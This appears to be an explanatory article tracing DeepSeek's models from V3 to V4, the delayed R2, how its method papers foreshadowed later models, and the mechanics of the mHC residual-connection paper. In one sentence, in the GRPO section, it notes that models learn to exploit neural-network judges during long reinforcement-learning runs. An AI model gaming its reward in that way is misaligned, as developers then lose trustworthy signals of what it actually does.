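# DeepSeek's mHC paper as a signal of its next flagship model

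## DeepSeek's models and the wait for R2, up to December 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou that develops large language models (programs that read and write text) and usually lets anyone download them. On 31 December 2025 it published a paper on Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC), a way of connecting the layers of a neural network. In January 2026 reporters and analysts took the paper as a sign that a new flagship model was near, and most of them called that model R2. DeepSeek instead released V4, which uses mHC, on 24 April 2026. The paper therefore revealed something about the next model, but it is harder to judge how much, partly because people had already been waiting for R2 for most of a year and were likely to see anything DeepSeek published that winter as a sign of it.

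### The company and its two lines of models

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. The fund made DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who was born in a Guangdong village in 1985, a billionaire. Reuters interviewed a dozen former employees, along with people from the trading business, for a profile that ran in Dawn as *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025). High-Flyer spent 1.2 billion yuan on two computing clusters in 2020 and 2021, before DeepSeek existed, and the second held around 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Chinese securities regulators asked why a fund needed so many but did not intervene. The former employees described DeepSeek as closer to a research lab than a business, and Liang told a Chinese outlet in 2024 that he had deliberately avoided spending heavily on apps.

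By February 2025, Liang had not given an interview for seven months. Reuters, citing an unnamed person familiar with official thinking, reported that Beijing had also told DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval. But the company kept publishing detailed technical papers. Outsiders therefore knew a great deal about how its models worked but had almost no on-the-record information about its plans, which partly explains why they read its papers so closely for hints.

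A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Pre-training, the long and expensive stage, produces a base model by training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In post-training, a shorter stage that follows, developers use examples and rewards to make the model answer questions well. A reasoning model is post-trained to write out many intermediate steps before its answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so the model can be very large while the computation per token stays small.

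DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 on 26 December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion, or about 5.5%, for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training it on 14.8 trillion tokens at $5.576 million. That figure covers only the final training run, at assumed rental rates for the chips, and excludes earlier research and trial runs. People who quoted it later often omitted these caveats.

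R1, a reasoning model, followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek (2025) announced it as the equal of OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning. R1 is V3 with different post-training. In *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes the two architectures as identical. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a Nature news article reprinted by Scientific American, explains the new training method. DeepSeek's researchers gave the model problems and rewarded it for correct answers, instead of giving it reasoning examples chosen by people. Through trial and error, it picked up habits such as checking its own work. This training cost $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million already spent on the base model.

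DeepSeek had two lines of models. The V line included the base models, and the R line added reasoning to them. On this pattern, an R model takes its architecture from a V model, so anyone who expected R2 to have a new architecture was in effect expecting a new V model too.

The dated list of releases that DeepSeek (2026) keeps in its documentation shows how the two lines went on from there.

| Date | Release | What it was |
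|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New base model and chat model |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | Reasoning model built on V3 |
| 25 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Update of V3 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | Update of R1 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with a thinking and a non-thinking mode |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Small update of V3.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Experimental model with a new form of attention |
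| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Full release on the V3.2-Exp architecture |

The list runs on to November 2026, and there is no R2 anywhere in it.

### The market shock of January 2025

The stock market reacted to R1 a week after its release. On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17%, cutting the company's value by more than $589 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell more than 10%. In Fortune, Nusca (2025) called Nvidia's loss the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. Reuters put the worldwide sell-off at over $1 trillion.

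Investors worried that if a small Chinese company could match OpenAI for a few million dollars, and on weaker chips, the world might need fewer of Nvidia's expensive ones. DeepSeek also charged its users less. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein estimated that its prices were between a twentieth and a fortieth of OpenAI's for equivalent models. Users paid by the token, however, and R1 could need more tokens, so the actual saving was smaller, at least compared with OpenAI's smaller models. Adnan Masood of the technology services firm UST told Reuters that in his laboratory's tests R1 often used three times as many tokens to reason as OpenAI's o3-mini.

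People who later forecast a second "DeepSeek moment" were comparing it to the fall in share prices on Monday 27 January. An attentive reader could have known all the technical details the week before. The $5.576 million figure had been public for a month, in a report on a model that, as Raschka recalls, few people noticed at first, and R1 had been out for seven days. The size of the fall is therefore a poor guide to how the next DeepSeek paper, or even the next good DeepSeek model, would affect share prices.

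### R2, planned for May

The first firm report of a successor to R1 came within weeks, in the February Reuters profile that Dawn carried. It cited three people familiar with DeepSeek who said the company was speeding up the launch. Two of them said DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in early May and now wanted it out as early as possible, but they gave no new date. The company hoped the model would be better at coding and able to reason in languages other than English. An executive at the Indian firm Zensar said the release "could be a pivotal moment in the AI industry". DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

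In May, DeepSeek released R1-0528, which it called a minor version upgrade. Raschka finds the architecture unchanged, with improved training and probably longer reasoning on DeepSeek's own servers. It was a good update, but not the R2 that the press had been promised, and by summer the coverage had turned to the delay.

Most explanations for the delay involve chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, when it blocked the A100. In 2023 it blocked the H800, the chip DeepSeek mainly used to train R1. In 2025 it also cut off the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, but in August it began licensing H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue (Goldman, 2025, *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*).

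On 26 June 2025 the technology news site The Information published "DeepSeek's Progress Stalled by U.S. Export Controls", which included two separate claims about R2. The first was that DeepSeek had not set a release date because Liang was not satisfied with the model's performance. Reuters' *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips* (2025) attributed this to two people with knowledge of the situation who had spoken to The Information. The second was that Nvidia server chips had become so scarce in China that customers there might not be able to adopt R2 as quickly or as widely as they had R1. That claim concerned chips for running the finished model, but The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage* merged it with the first and reported that export controls were disrupting R2's development.

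The Financial Times offered another explanation on 14 August. Its three sources said R2 had slipped from May mainly because of trouble with Huawei's chips, according to the Investing.com story *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025). Officials had encouraged DeepSeek to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend processors after R1 came out, but the attempt to train R2 on them had failed. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team still could not complete a successful training run, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) noted that Beijing had warned Chinese AI firms off Nvidia's H20 only days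 before.

The June and August accounts are just about compatible, since a team that loses months to failed training runs may well end up with a model its chief executive dislikes. But they emphasize different causes, and Business Today (2025) reported a third version from Chinese media, in which Liang held the model back to fine-tune it. All the sources in the June and August stories were anonymous, and DeepSeek confirmed none of their claims. The reports are fairly good evidence that a project called R2 existed and was late, but much weaker evidence for any single reason for the delay. They also leave open whether the work ended up in a model with another name.

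At the end of August, The Information reported that DeepSeek would train some of its models on Huawei's chips. On 10 December, citing six people, it reported that the company was developing its next major model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. The sources said smugglers had brought the chips in. The opening of the December story used the term "next major model", while the June story's opening used "R2".

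### V3.1 and the case against a separate R2

On 21 August 2025, a week after the Financial Times story, DeepSeek released V3.1. Until then it had offered V3 for quick answers and R1 for problems that needed working through. V3.1, which DeepSeek described as "one model, two modes", did both, and users of the chatbot could switch between "Think" and "Non-Think" with a button.

DeepSeek post-trained V3.1 to either write out its reasoning before answering or answer directly, using the same parameters for both modes. According to its model card, the chat template determines which mode the model uses. This template is the fixed format that software wraps around a user's message before it reaches the model, marking where the message begins and where the reply should start. Each mode has its own version of the template.

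Developers who pay to use DeepSeek's models in their own software select a model by name. In January 2025 the name "deepseek-reasoner" referred to R1, but from August it referred to V3.1 in thinking mode. DeepSeek advertised this mode as faster than R1-0528, and The Decoder reported that V3.1 beat R1 on benchmarks. The R1 label also disappeared from the chatbot, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek launches upgraded AI system with stronger agent capability* reported that this led observers to ask whether DeepSeek had postponed or dropped R2. Since V3.1 had replaced R1, releasing a separate R2 would have meant going back to maintaining two models instead of one.

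Alibaba's Qwen team also released Qwen3 as a hybrid of this kind, but later split it into separate models, which, Raschka writes, were easier to develop and did better at their own tasks. In December 2025, Raschka thought DeepSeek might still be working on a dedicated R2, and regarded R1 as mainly a research project for testing reasoning methods. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which The Decoder cited, found that V3.1 could not call outside tools in reasoning mode, and expected this to limit the model's use in agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps.

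Still, DeepSeek itself publicly switched "deepseek-reasoner", and the change took effect at once, which makes it better evidence of the company's direction than anything the anonymous sources had supplied. Some people inferred that direction. *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, included a reading of V3.1 as a trial balloon for a V4 that would be "unified out of the box", with reasoning built in from the start. Much of the press did not make that inference, and Business Today's story on the V3.1 release described the industry as still waiting for a flagship to succeed R1.

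V3.1 was otherwise a modest step. DeepSeek kept V3's architecture and continued its pre-training on another 840 billion tokens, mainly so the model could handle longer texts. In a WeChat post, the company also mentioned a feature that could suit the model to Chinese-made chips. The Express Tribune took this as a possible sign that DeepSeek was positioning its models for domestic hardware.

### V3.2-Exp and V3.2

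The architecture did change on 29 September 2025, when DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp (short for "experimental"). DeepSeek's model card described it as "an intermediate step toward our next-generation architecture". Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Debuts 'Sparse Attention' Next-Generation AI Model* (2025) quoted that description the next day and added that DeepSeek had indicated it was working with Chinese chipmakers on the model.

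The new component was DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Attention is how a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. Usually the model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. In DeepSeek's version, a small component called the indexer first gives every earlier token a rough relevance score, and the model applies full attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, about the longest that V3.2-Exp accepts, that is less than 2% of the earlier tokens. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but it uses so little computation on each that the overall saving is large. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half on the day of the release.

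V3.2-Exp was no more capable than its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, and DeepSeek did not intend it to be. The release was a test of a new attention mechanism, and the researchers matched the two models' training so that any difference in the results would come from that change. Both models scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. V3.2-Exp scored slightly lower on some harder tests, with 19.8 against 21.7 on Humanity's Last Exam and 83.6 against 86.1 on problems from a Harvard-MIT mathematics competition. It did better on competitive programming, with a rating of 2121 against 2046. Raschka guessed in September that the release was also meant to get other people's software ready for a larger model with the same unusual attention mechanism.

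That guess was right. On 1 December 2025 DeepSeek (2025) released V3.2, which had "exactly the same architecture" as V3.2-Exp and much more post-training. DeepSeek described V3.2 and its companion, V3.2-Speciale, as "reasoning-first models built for agents", and rated V3.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5. V3.2-Speciale reasoned at greater length and reached gold-medal standard in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but DeepSeek offered it only until 15 December and without tool use. V3.2 could call tools while reasoning, which closed the gap that Artificial Analysis had found in V3.1.

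By then a V model was doing everything that the February reports had led people to expect from an R model, except perhaps for the languages, which DeepSeek's announcement doesn't mention. Yet V3.2 was in many ways still V3. DeepSeek's technical documentation (2026) gives the same 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion in use, and lists sparse attention, added by further training, as the only change to the architecture since V3.1-Terminus. DeepSeek had last released a base model pre-trained from scratch almost a year earlier. Raschka thought a year was reasonable for so much work, but had seen people on social media call the team dead or a one-hit wonder. V3.2 had the same architecture as V3.2-Exp, so if V3.2-Exp was an intermediate step, the next-generation architecture that DeepSeek had mentioned in September was still to come.

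## Earlier DeepSeek papers and the models that followed, 2024 and 2025

People who searched DeepSeek's papers for signs of its next model at the end of 2025 had precedent for doing so. DeepSeek's researchers published three techniques in 2024, and each was in a new DeepSeek base model within about four months of its paper. Two went into V2, V3's predecessor, which came out in May 2024, and the other went into V3. But the record is short, and it includes two papers from 2025 that are hard to count as successful predictors. It is also a much better guide to what a model will contain than to when the model will arrive.

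DeepSeek publishes technical reports, which describe models it is releasing, and method papers, which describe a technique and its results on test models, with no product release. A report that comes out with or after its model cannot foreshadow that model, so evidence that DeepSeek's papers foreshadow its models has to come from the method papers.

### Technical reports and their dates

The reports on V3 and R1 are probably DeepSeek's most famous papers, and neither appeared before its model. DeepSeek published the V3 report on 26 December 2024, the day it announced V3. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that DeepSeek had posted the model's parameters online a day earlier with no documentation. The report appeared on arXiv, the site where AI researchers post most of their papers, on 27 December. The R1 report appeared there on 22 January 2025, two days after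 R1's release.

A technical report can reveal something about the next model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published 25 days before R1 came out, mentions that the company trained V3 partly on reasoning taken from "the DeepSeek-R1 series of models". DeepSeek had already released an early version, R1-Lite, on 20 November, according to its list of releases. In the V3.2 report of December 2025, DeepSeek was more direct about its next model than in any of the method papers. It admitted that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models, and said it planned to fix this by putting more computation into pre-training. It did so with V4. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3.

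DeepSeek has also disclosed techniques long after it began using them. In a mixture-of-experts model, the generation and training software can send the same token to different experts, which makes reinforcement learning unstable. To prevent this, DeepSeek records which experts handled each token during generation and uses the same ones in training. It described this method in the V3.2 report in December 2025 and said it had used it since V3-0324, released that March. A paper's date is therefore only a rough guide to when a technique enters DeepSeek's models. A method paper might describe something that DeepSeek is considering, has already chosen, or has tried and will drop.

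### DeepSeekMoE, in V2 and V3

The clearest precedent is how DeepSeek divides a model into experts. In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores the sub-networks, or experts, and picks the highest-scoring few for each token. At the start of 2024, a typical design had eight or 16 experts and used one or two per token.

In *DeepSeekMoE* (January 2024), Dai, Deng and colleagues identified two weaknesses in that design. With so few experts, each has to cover unrelated kinds of knowledge, and several end up learning the same common knowledge. To fix the first, they split each expert into smaller ones and used more of them per token, which leaves the total computation unchanged. Picking two experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and picking eight out of 64 allows more than 4.4 billion. To address the duplicated knowledge, they set aside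 a few shared experts that process every token, so that the others can specialize.

DeepSeek tested the design first on a model with 2 billion parameters and then on one with 16 billion. The larger model did about as well as Meta's LLaMA2 7B with about 40% of the computation. DeepSeek also reported early results from a model with 145 billion parameters.

V2 followed in May with the same design at 236 billion parameters. *From Llama-2 Replication to DeepSeek V3.2&R1* (2026), a secondary history of the company's research, gives the number of experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. V2 has two shared experts and 160 others, of which it uses six per token. V3 has one shared expert and 256 others, of which it uses eight. The design took four months to reach V2 and 11 to reach V3. A careful reader could have guessed in January 2024 that DeepSeek would use the design in later models, because the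 company had trained a 145-billion-parameter test model of it, and few companies do that for a design they don't mean to use.

A reader of DeepSeek's earlier papers would still have missed V2's most important change, Multi-head Latent Attention, because DeepSeek first described it in V2's own technical report rather than in a separate method paper. The technique compresses what the model has to store about earlier tokens, and by the history's figures it cut that memory by 93%.

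### GRPO, in V2 and R1

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) presents a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. Most of the paper describes how the team collected 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from the web, but it also introduces the training algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a scoring system rates the attempt, and the training algorithm makes highly rated attempts more likely. The algorithm needs to know whether an attempt was better or worse than expected. The standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network, called the critic, to supply the expectation. Shao and colleagues' algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does without the critic, which saves a good deal of memory and computation. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and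 each answer competes with the group's average. For answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model generates 16 answers and four are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

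GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek used it on V2 three months later, according to the history, and on R1 after 11 months. The R1 report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes groups of 16 answers, as in the example above. R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

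GRPO carried over to R1, but nobody could have predicted R1 from the February 2024 paper. Much of R1's success came from applying GRPO to V3's base model, which did not exist yet, and from the choice of reward. Shao and colleagues had compared rewards for final answers with rewards for individual steps. For reasoning problems, R1's developers relied on simple rules, such as checking a final number or running the code. They decided against using a neural network to judge answers or steps, because models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. DeepSeek kept changing the algorithm after R1. In the V3.2 report's version, the advantage is just the reward minus the group's mean.

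### Load balancing, in V3

The router in a mixture-of-experts model tends to favor a few experts. Those experts get more training and improve, so the router favors them still more, and the imbalance grows unless someone intervenes. In the worst case, most of the model is wasted. Even a mild imbalance slows training, because different experts sit on different chips and the chips with little to do have to wait for the busy ones.

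Developers usually address uneven routing by adding a penalty for it, called an auxiliary loss, to the model's training objective. But spreading the work evenly can conflict with predicting text. A strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text, but the load stays uneven if the penalty is weak.

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2024) replaced the penalty with a bias for each expert, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it chooses which experts to use. After every batch of training data, the bias goes down by a small fixed step (0.001 in the best setting) for each overloaded expert and up by the same amount for each underused one. The bias affects which experts are chosen but not how much weight the model gives to their output, so it doesn't interfere with learning to predict text.

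The researchers tested the method on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the smaller model, the busiest expert in a layer handled on average 72% more than an even share under the old method, and the new method cut the excess to 4%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50. Results for the 3-billion-parameter model were similar.

Four months later DeepSeek used the method in V3, which has more than 200 times as many parameters as the larger test model. V3 still has a small auxiliary loss that penalizes extreme imbalance within a single text. It also scores the experts with a sigmoid function, as Wang and colleagues had in their tests. A sigmoid rates each expert independently, while the more common softmax makes them compete for a fixed total. DeepSeek replaced the sigmoid only in V4. The reuse of such a minor choice suggests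 that the researchers were testing on something close to the company's working design.

### Native Sparse Attention and V3.2-Exp

The first of the two 2025 papers, February's *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), is a partial match. It addresses the computation that attention requires in long texts. The paper estimates that when a model is working with 64,000 tokens of text, attention takes up 70 to 80% of the time needed to produce each new token.

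Yuan and colleagues' design attends to earlier text through three parallel branches. The first compresses each block of neighboring tokens into a single summary and attends to the summaries. The second uses the scores from those summaries to select the most relevant blocks and attends to every token in them. The third attends to a sliding window of the most recent tokens. The model learns how much weight to give each branch. Yuan and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with this design on 260 billion tokens. On average, it did slightly better than a matching model with full attention, and it ran much faster on long texts.

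"Native Sparse Attention" argues that a model should have sparse attention from the start of pre-training (hence "native"), because adding it later pushes the model off the course set by its earlier training. The paper also recommends selecting whole blocks of tokens, because chips read adjacent data much faster than scattered data.

DeepSeek applied neither lesson in V3.2-Exp, the sparse-attention model it released seven months later. It started from V3.1-Terminus, a finished model, and added attention that selected individual tokens, with no summaries or sliding window. DeepSeek first trained only the indexer, the small component that scores earlier tokens, for 1,000 steps to imitate the model's existing full attention. It then trained the whole model for 15,000 more steps, on 944 billion tokens, to work with the indexer's selections. The V3.2 report cites Yuan and colleagues once, on how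 to share stored data efficiently among several queries.

The contradiction is somewhat milder than it looks, because Yuan and colleagues were mainly objecting to methods that make attention sparse only when people run the finished model, and 944 billion tokens of further training largely meets that objection. Still, someone who predicted in February 2025 that DeepSeek's next architecture would use Native Sparse Attention would have been right about sparse attention but wrong about the specific method.

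At the end of 2025, Yuan and colleagues' paper looked like a poor guide to DeepSeek's later models, but by April 2026 V4 had made it look partly right. One of V4's two kinds of attention layer compresses the stored entries, uses V3.2's indexer to pick the most relevant compressed entries, and adds a small sliding window. The layer uses all three ideas from the paper, published 14 months earlier, but the paper didn't propose the indexer.

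### The reward model paper and R2

The other 2025 paper misled people. R1's rules worked because a program can check a mathematical answer or run code, but no program can check an essay or advice. For those, developers use a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. R1's reward model for helpfulness gave each answer a single number.

In April 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a reward model that explains its scores. Given a question and some candidate answers, the model first writes principles for judging that question, then critiques each answer, and finally scores each one from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues trained it with GRPO. The reward was +1 when the model gave its highest score to the answer marked as best in the data, and −1 otherwise. The model can write different principles each time it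 runs, so repeated runs judge the answers from more points of view. Liu and colleagues ran it up to 32 times per question and added up the scores, using another small model to filter out poor judgments. They found that running a 27-billion-parameter judge many times could work better than training a much larger one, up to 671 billion parameters.

Some reporters who were already expecting R2 took the paper as a sign that the model was about to appear. The timing fitted the reported plan for a release in early May. But R2 never appeared, and nothing in the paper had pointed to a launch. Liu and colleagues built their test model on Google's Gemma-2-27B, not on a DeepSeek model. They promised to release their reward models, which are used to train other models, but didn't mention a new reasoning model.

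The paper may have been a better guide to technique. Eight months after it appeared, DeepSeek trained V3.2 on tasks without checkable answers using a generative reward model with separate criteria for each prompt, which sounds a lot like Liu and colleagues' principles. The V3.2 report covers this in one sentence and does not cite their paper, and other researchers were also working on generative reward models. DeepSeek's method could be the same one, a descendant of it, or a separate development.

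### Papers that led to no flagship

Some of DeepSeek's papers on specialist models did not lead to a flagship. Three of them, two from 2024 and one from 2025, cover DeepSeek-Prover, a series of models that write computer-checkable mathematical proofs in a formal language. They led to better provers, but not to a V or R model. DeepSeekMath-V2, a paper on checking mathematical proofs, came out in November 2025. DeepSeek used the paper's data and reward method a few days later, but only in the experimental V3.2-Speciale. The gap was so short that the two projects must have run in parallel.

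The table gives lags in calendar months, from the month of the paper to the month of the release.

| Paper | Published | Technique | Models that used it by December 2025 | Lag in months | Used as published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | January 2024 | Small and shared experts | V2, V3 | 4, 11 | Yes |
| Shao and colleagues | February 2024 | GRPO | V2, R1 | 3, 11 | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | August 2024 | Load balancing by bias | V3 | 4 | Yes |
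| Yuan and colleagues | February 2025 | Native Sparse Attention | V3.2-Exp, with a different sparse attention | 7 | No |
| Liu and colleagues | April 2025 | Reward model that writes principles | V3.2, with a similar reward model | 8 | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-Prover and Prover-V1.5 | 2024 | Formal proofs | None | – | No |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 2025 | Formal proofs | None | – | No |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | November 2025 | Checking of written proofs | V3.2-Speciale only | Under 1 | Experimental version only |

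DeepSeek released no new flagship between R1 and the end of 2025, so the fairest test for the 2025 papers is V3.2, the closest model to a flagship. Three of the five general method papers (60%) introduced methods that DeepSeek then used in their published form in its next flagship, or in V3.2 for the 2025 papers. Adding the four specialist papers makes the share three out of nine (33%). Also counting the three doubtful cases, which are sparse attention, the reward model and DeepSeekMath-V2, raises it to six out of nine (67%). Including DeepSeek's published work on image models and computing clusters would probably lower the share.

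For the three clear successes, the median lag between the paper and the first new model that used the technique is four months. But the lags to V3 and R1, the models that made these techniques famous, are 11, 11 and four months, with a median of 11. Both medians exclude techniques that were never used in a model.

There were few outward signs of which papers' methods DeepSeek would use in later models. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on the smallest models of the five papers, yet it was in V3 four months later. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, co-wrote DeepSeekMoE and Native Sparse Attention but not the other three, so his authorship doesn't distinguish the successful papers either.

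### Selection on the outcome

A forecaster who has a new paper but no model yet needs to know how many similar papers described techniques that no later model used. Histories of DeepSeek's models usually miss those papers because they start with V3 or R1 and work back to the papers behind it. That search always finds some, because developers build every large model from techniques that somebody has already described. Statisticians call this selecting on the outcome, which means picking cases because of how they turned out and then treating them as typical.

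The secondary history can mislead readers unintentionally through what it leaves out. It arranges 13 papers in two lines of descent, "each one building directly on the innovations of the last". It includes the three DeepSeek-Prover papers as steps toward later work, but omits Native Sparse Attention and the reward model paper, the two that are hardest to score. It also omits the load-balancing paper, so the list was hardly limited to successes by design.

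The count of five has the same flaw, because DeepSeekMath is on the list only because GRPO became famous. In February 2024 it looked like a report on a small specialist model, as the DeepSeek-Prover papers do now, and readers had no particular reason to classify it differently. Nine is therefore the fairer denominator for judging a paper on the day it appears, although a paper about a language model's basic architecture has more obvious uses in a flagship than one about formal proofs.

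### How far a new paper should move a forecast

Bayes' rule can turn the record into a forecast. It multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the forecast is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The mHC paper should make a forecaster much more confident, though not certain, that DeepSeek's next flagship will have a new way of connecting its layers, which is the paper's subject. In early December 2025, before the paper appeared, a forecaster might have put the chance at 10% (a figure invented for this example, equal to odds of 1 to 9). Three successes in five is too small a sample to take at face value, so a standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving four in seven, or 57%. Moving from 10% to 57% requires a likelihood ratio of 12. With the wider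 count of three in nine, the same correction gives four in eleven, or 36%, and a ratio of about 5.

The result for timing is very different. DeepSeek released flagships in May 2024, December 2024 and January 2025. In nine of the 20 months from January 2024 to August 2025, a flagship was no more than four months away, so a forecaster who knew only the release dates would have put the chance of a release within four months at 45%. Three of the five method papers came out in those nine months and two in the other 11. The likelihood ratio is therefore (3/9) ÷ (2/11), or about 1.8, and a method paper raises the chance from 45% to 60%.

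With a three-month window, seven of the 21 months from January 2024 to September 2025 qualify, which gives a starting chance of 33%. Only one of the five papers, DeepSeekMath, falls in those seven months, and the other four fall in the remaining 14. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5, and a new paper lowers the chance of a flagship within three months to 20%. Changing the window by one month reverses the effect, so it is noise. The ratio is probably near 1, and a method paper should barely change a forecast of the release date.

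Researchers test what interests their employer, so a paper's subject reflects the company's interests. Its date depends more on things like when internships end and when conference deadlines fall. Three of the five method papers had lead authors who did the work as interns, and Native Sparse Attention appeared at ACL, an academic conference. A flagship's date depends on how a months-long pre-training run turns out and whether the company has the chips for it.

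Test versions of models have been a better guide to release dates than method papers. R1 came out two months after R1-Lite, and V3.2 about two months after V3.2-Exp. These are only two cases, but a company needs a working model to release a test version, and it can publish a method paper without one.

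## What the mHC paper proposed and tested, 31 December 2025

DeepSeek's last paper of 2025 was a method paper about the residual connection, the path that carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the layer's output. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) started from a wider version of that path designed by researchers at ByteDance. They found that it became unstable in a large model and fixed this with a constraint from matrix theory. They tested the method on models built like V3, reworked DeepSeek's own training software to fit it, and mentioned large in-house training runs. A careful reader could therefore suspect from the start that the company meant to use the method, though the paper didn't name a future product.

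### From one stream to several

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes that list through dozens of layers. With a residual connection, each layer adds its result to the list instead of replacing it:

*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *F*(*x*ₗ)

Here *x*ₗ is the list that enters layer *l*, and *F* is whatever the layer computes. Repeating the formula up to some later layer *k* gives

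*x*ₖ = *x*ₗ + *F*(*x*ₗ) + *F*(*x*ₗ₊₁) + … + *F*(*x*ₖ₋₁).

The first term is the original list multiplied by exactly 1, so the early signal arrives intact whatever the layers in between add. The same is true in reverse for the gradient, the correction signal that training sends back from the last layer to the first. This property, called identity mapping, is a large part of why very deep networks train reliably.

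The drawback is that a single stream has to carry everything. ByteDance's Hyper-Connections (HC), from 2024, widen the path into *n* parallel streams, each as long as the original list. Four is the usual number. Making the layers themselves four times as wide would cost far more computation, so HC keeps them at their old size and changes how they connect to the streams:

1. A set of read-in weights blends the *n* streams into one input of normal size.
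2. The layer does its usual computation once.
3. A set of write-out weights determines how much of the result goes into each stream.
4. A mixing matrix with *n* rows and *n* columns moves information between the streams, where an ordinary network would just copy the one stream forward.

As a formula, this is

*X*ₗ₊₁ = *M*ₗ*X*ₗ + *w*ₗᵀ*F*(*r*ₗ*X*ₗ),

where *X*ₗ holds the *n* streams as rows, *r*ₗ is the row of read-in weights, *w*ₗ is the row of write-out weights (the ᵀ turns it into a column), and *M*ₗ is the mixing matrix. The model computes all three afresh for every token, from learned parameters and the current contents of the streams. That takes little arithmetic, because *n* is 4 and each stream in DeepSeek's largest test model is 2,560 numbers long.

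Preliminary tests by Xie and colleagues suggested that the mixing matrix matters most. Full HC lowered the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, by 0.027. Learned mixing alone, with fixed read-in and write-out weights, lowered it by 0.022.

### Why unrestricted mixing amplifies signals

In HC, the early signal arrives multiplied by the product of all the mixing matrices on the way, *M*ₖ₋₁ … *M*ₗ₊₁*M*ₗ, rather than by 1. Training can freely raise or lower the entries of those matrices, and nothing in the design keeps the product near 1.

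Even a small gain or loss at each step can leave the signal far too large or too small by the end. Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part (in DeepSeek's models, mostly the experts), and each part has its own residual connection, so a 30-layer model has 60 steps. Multiplying the signal by 1.1 at each step makes it about 300 times larger (1.1⁶⁰), while multiplying it by 0.9 leaves only about 0.2% of it.

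Xie and colleagues measured this in a 27-billion-parameter HC model with 30 layers. They calculated the forward signal's gain as the largest row sum of the product matrix, ignoring sign, and the gradient's gain as the largest column sum. The gain peaked at about 3,000, which an average gain of 1.14 per step would produce over 60 steps.

### Doubly stochastic matrices

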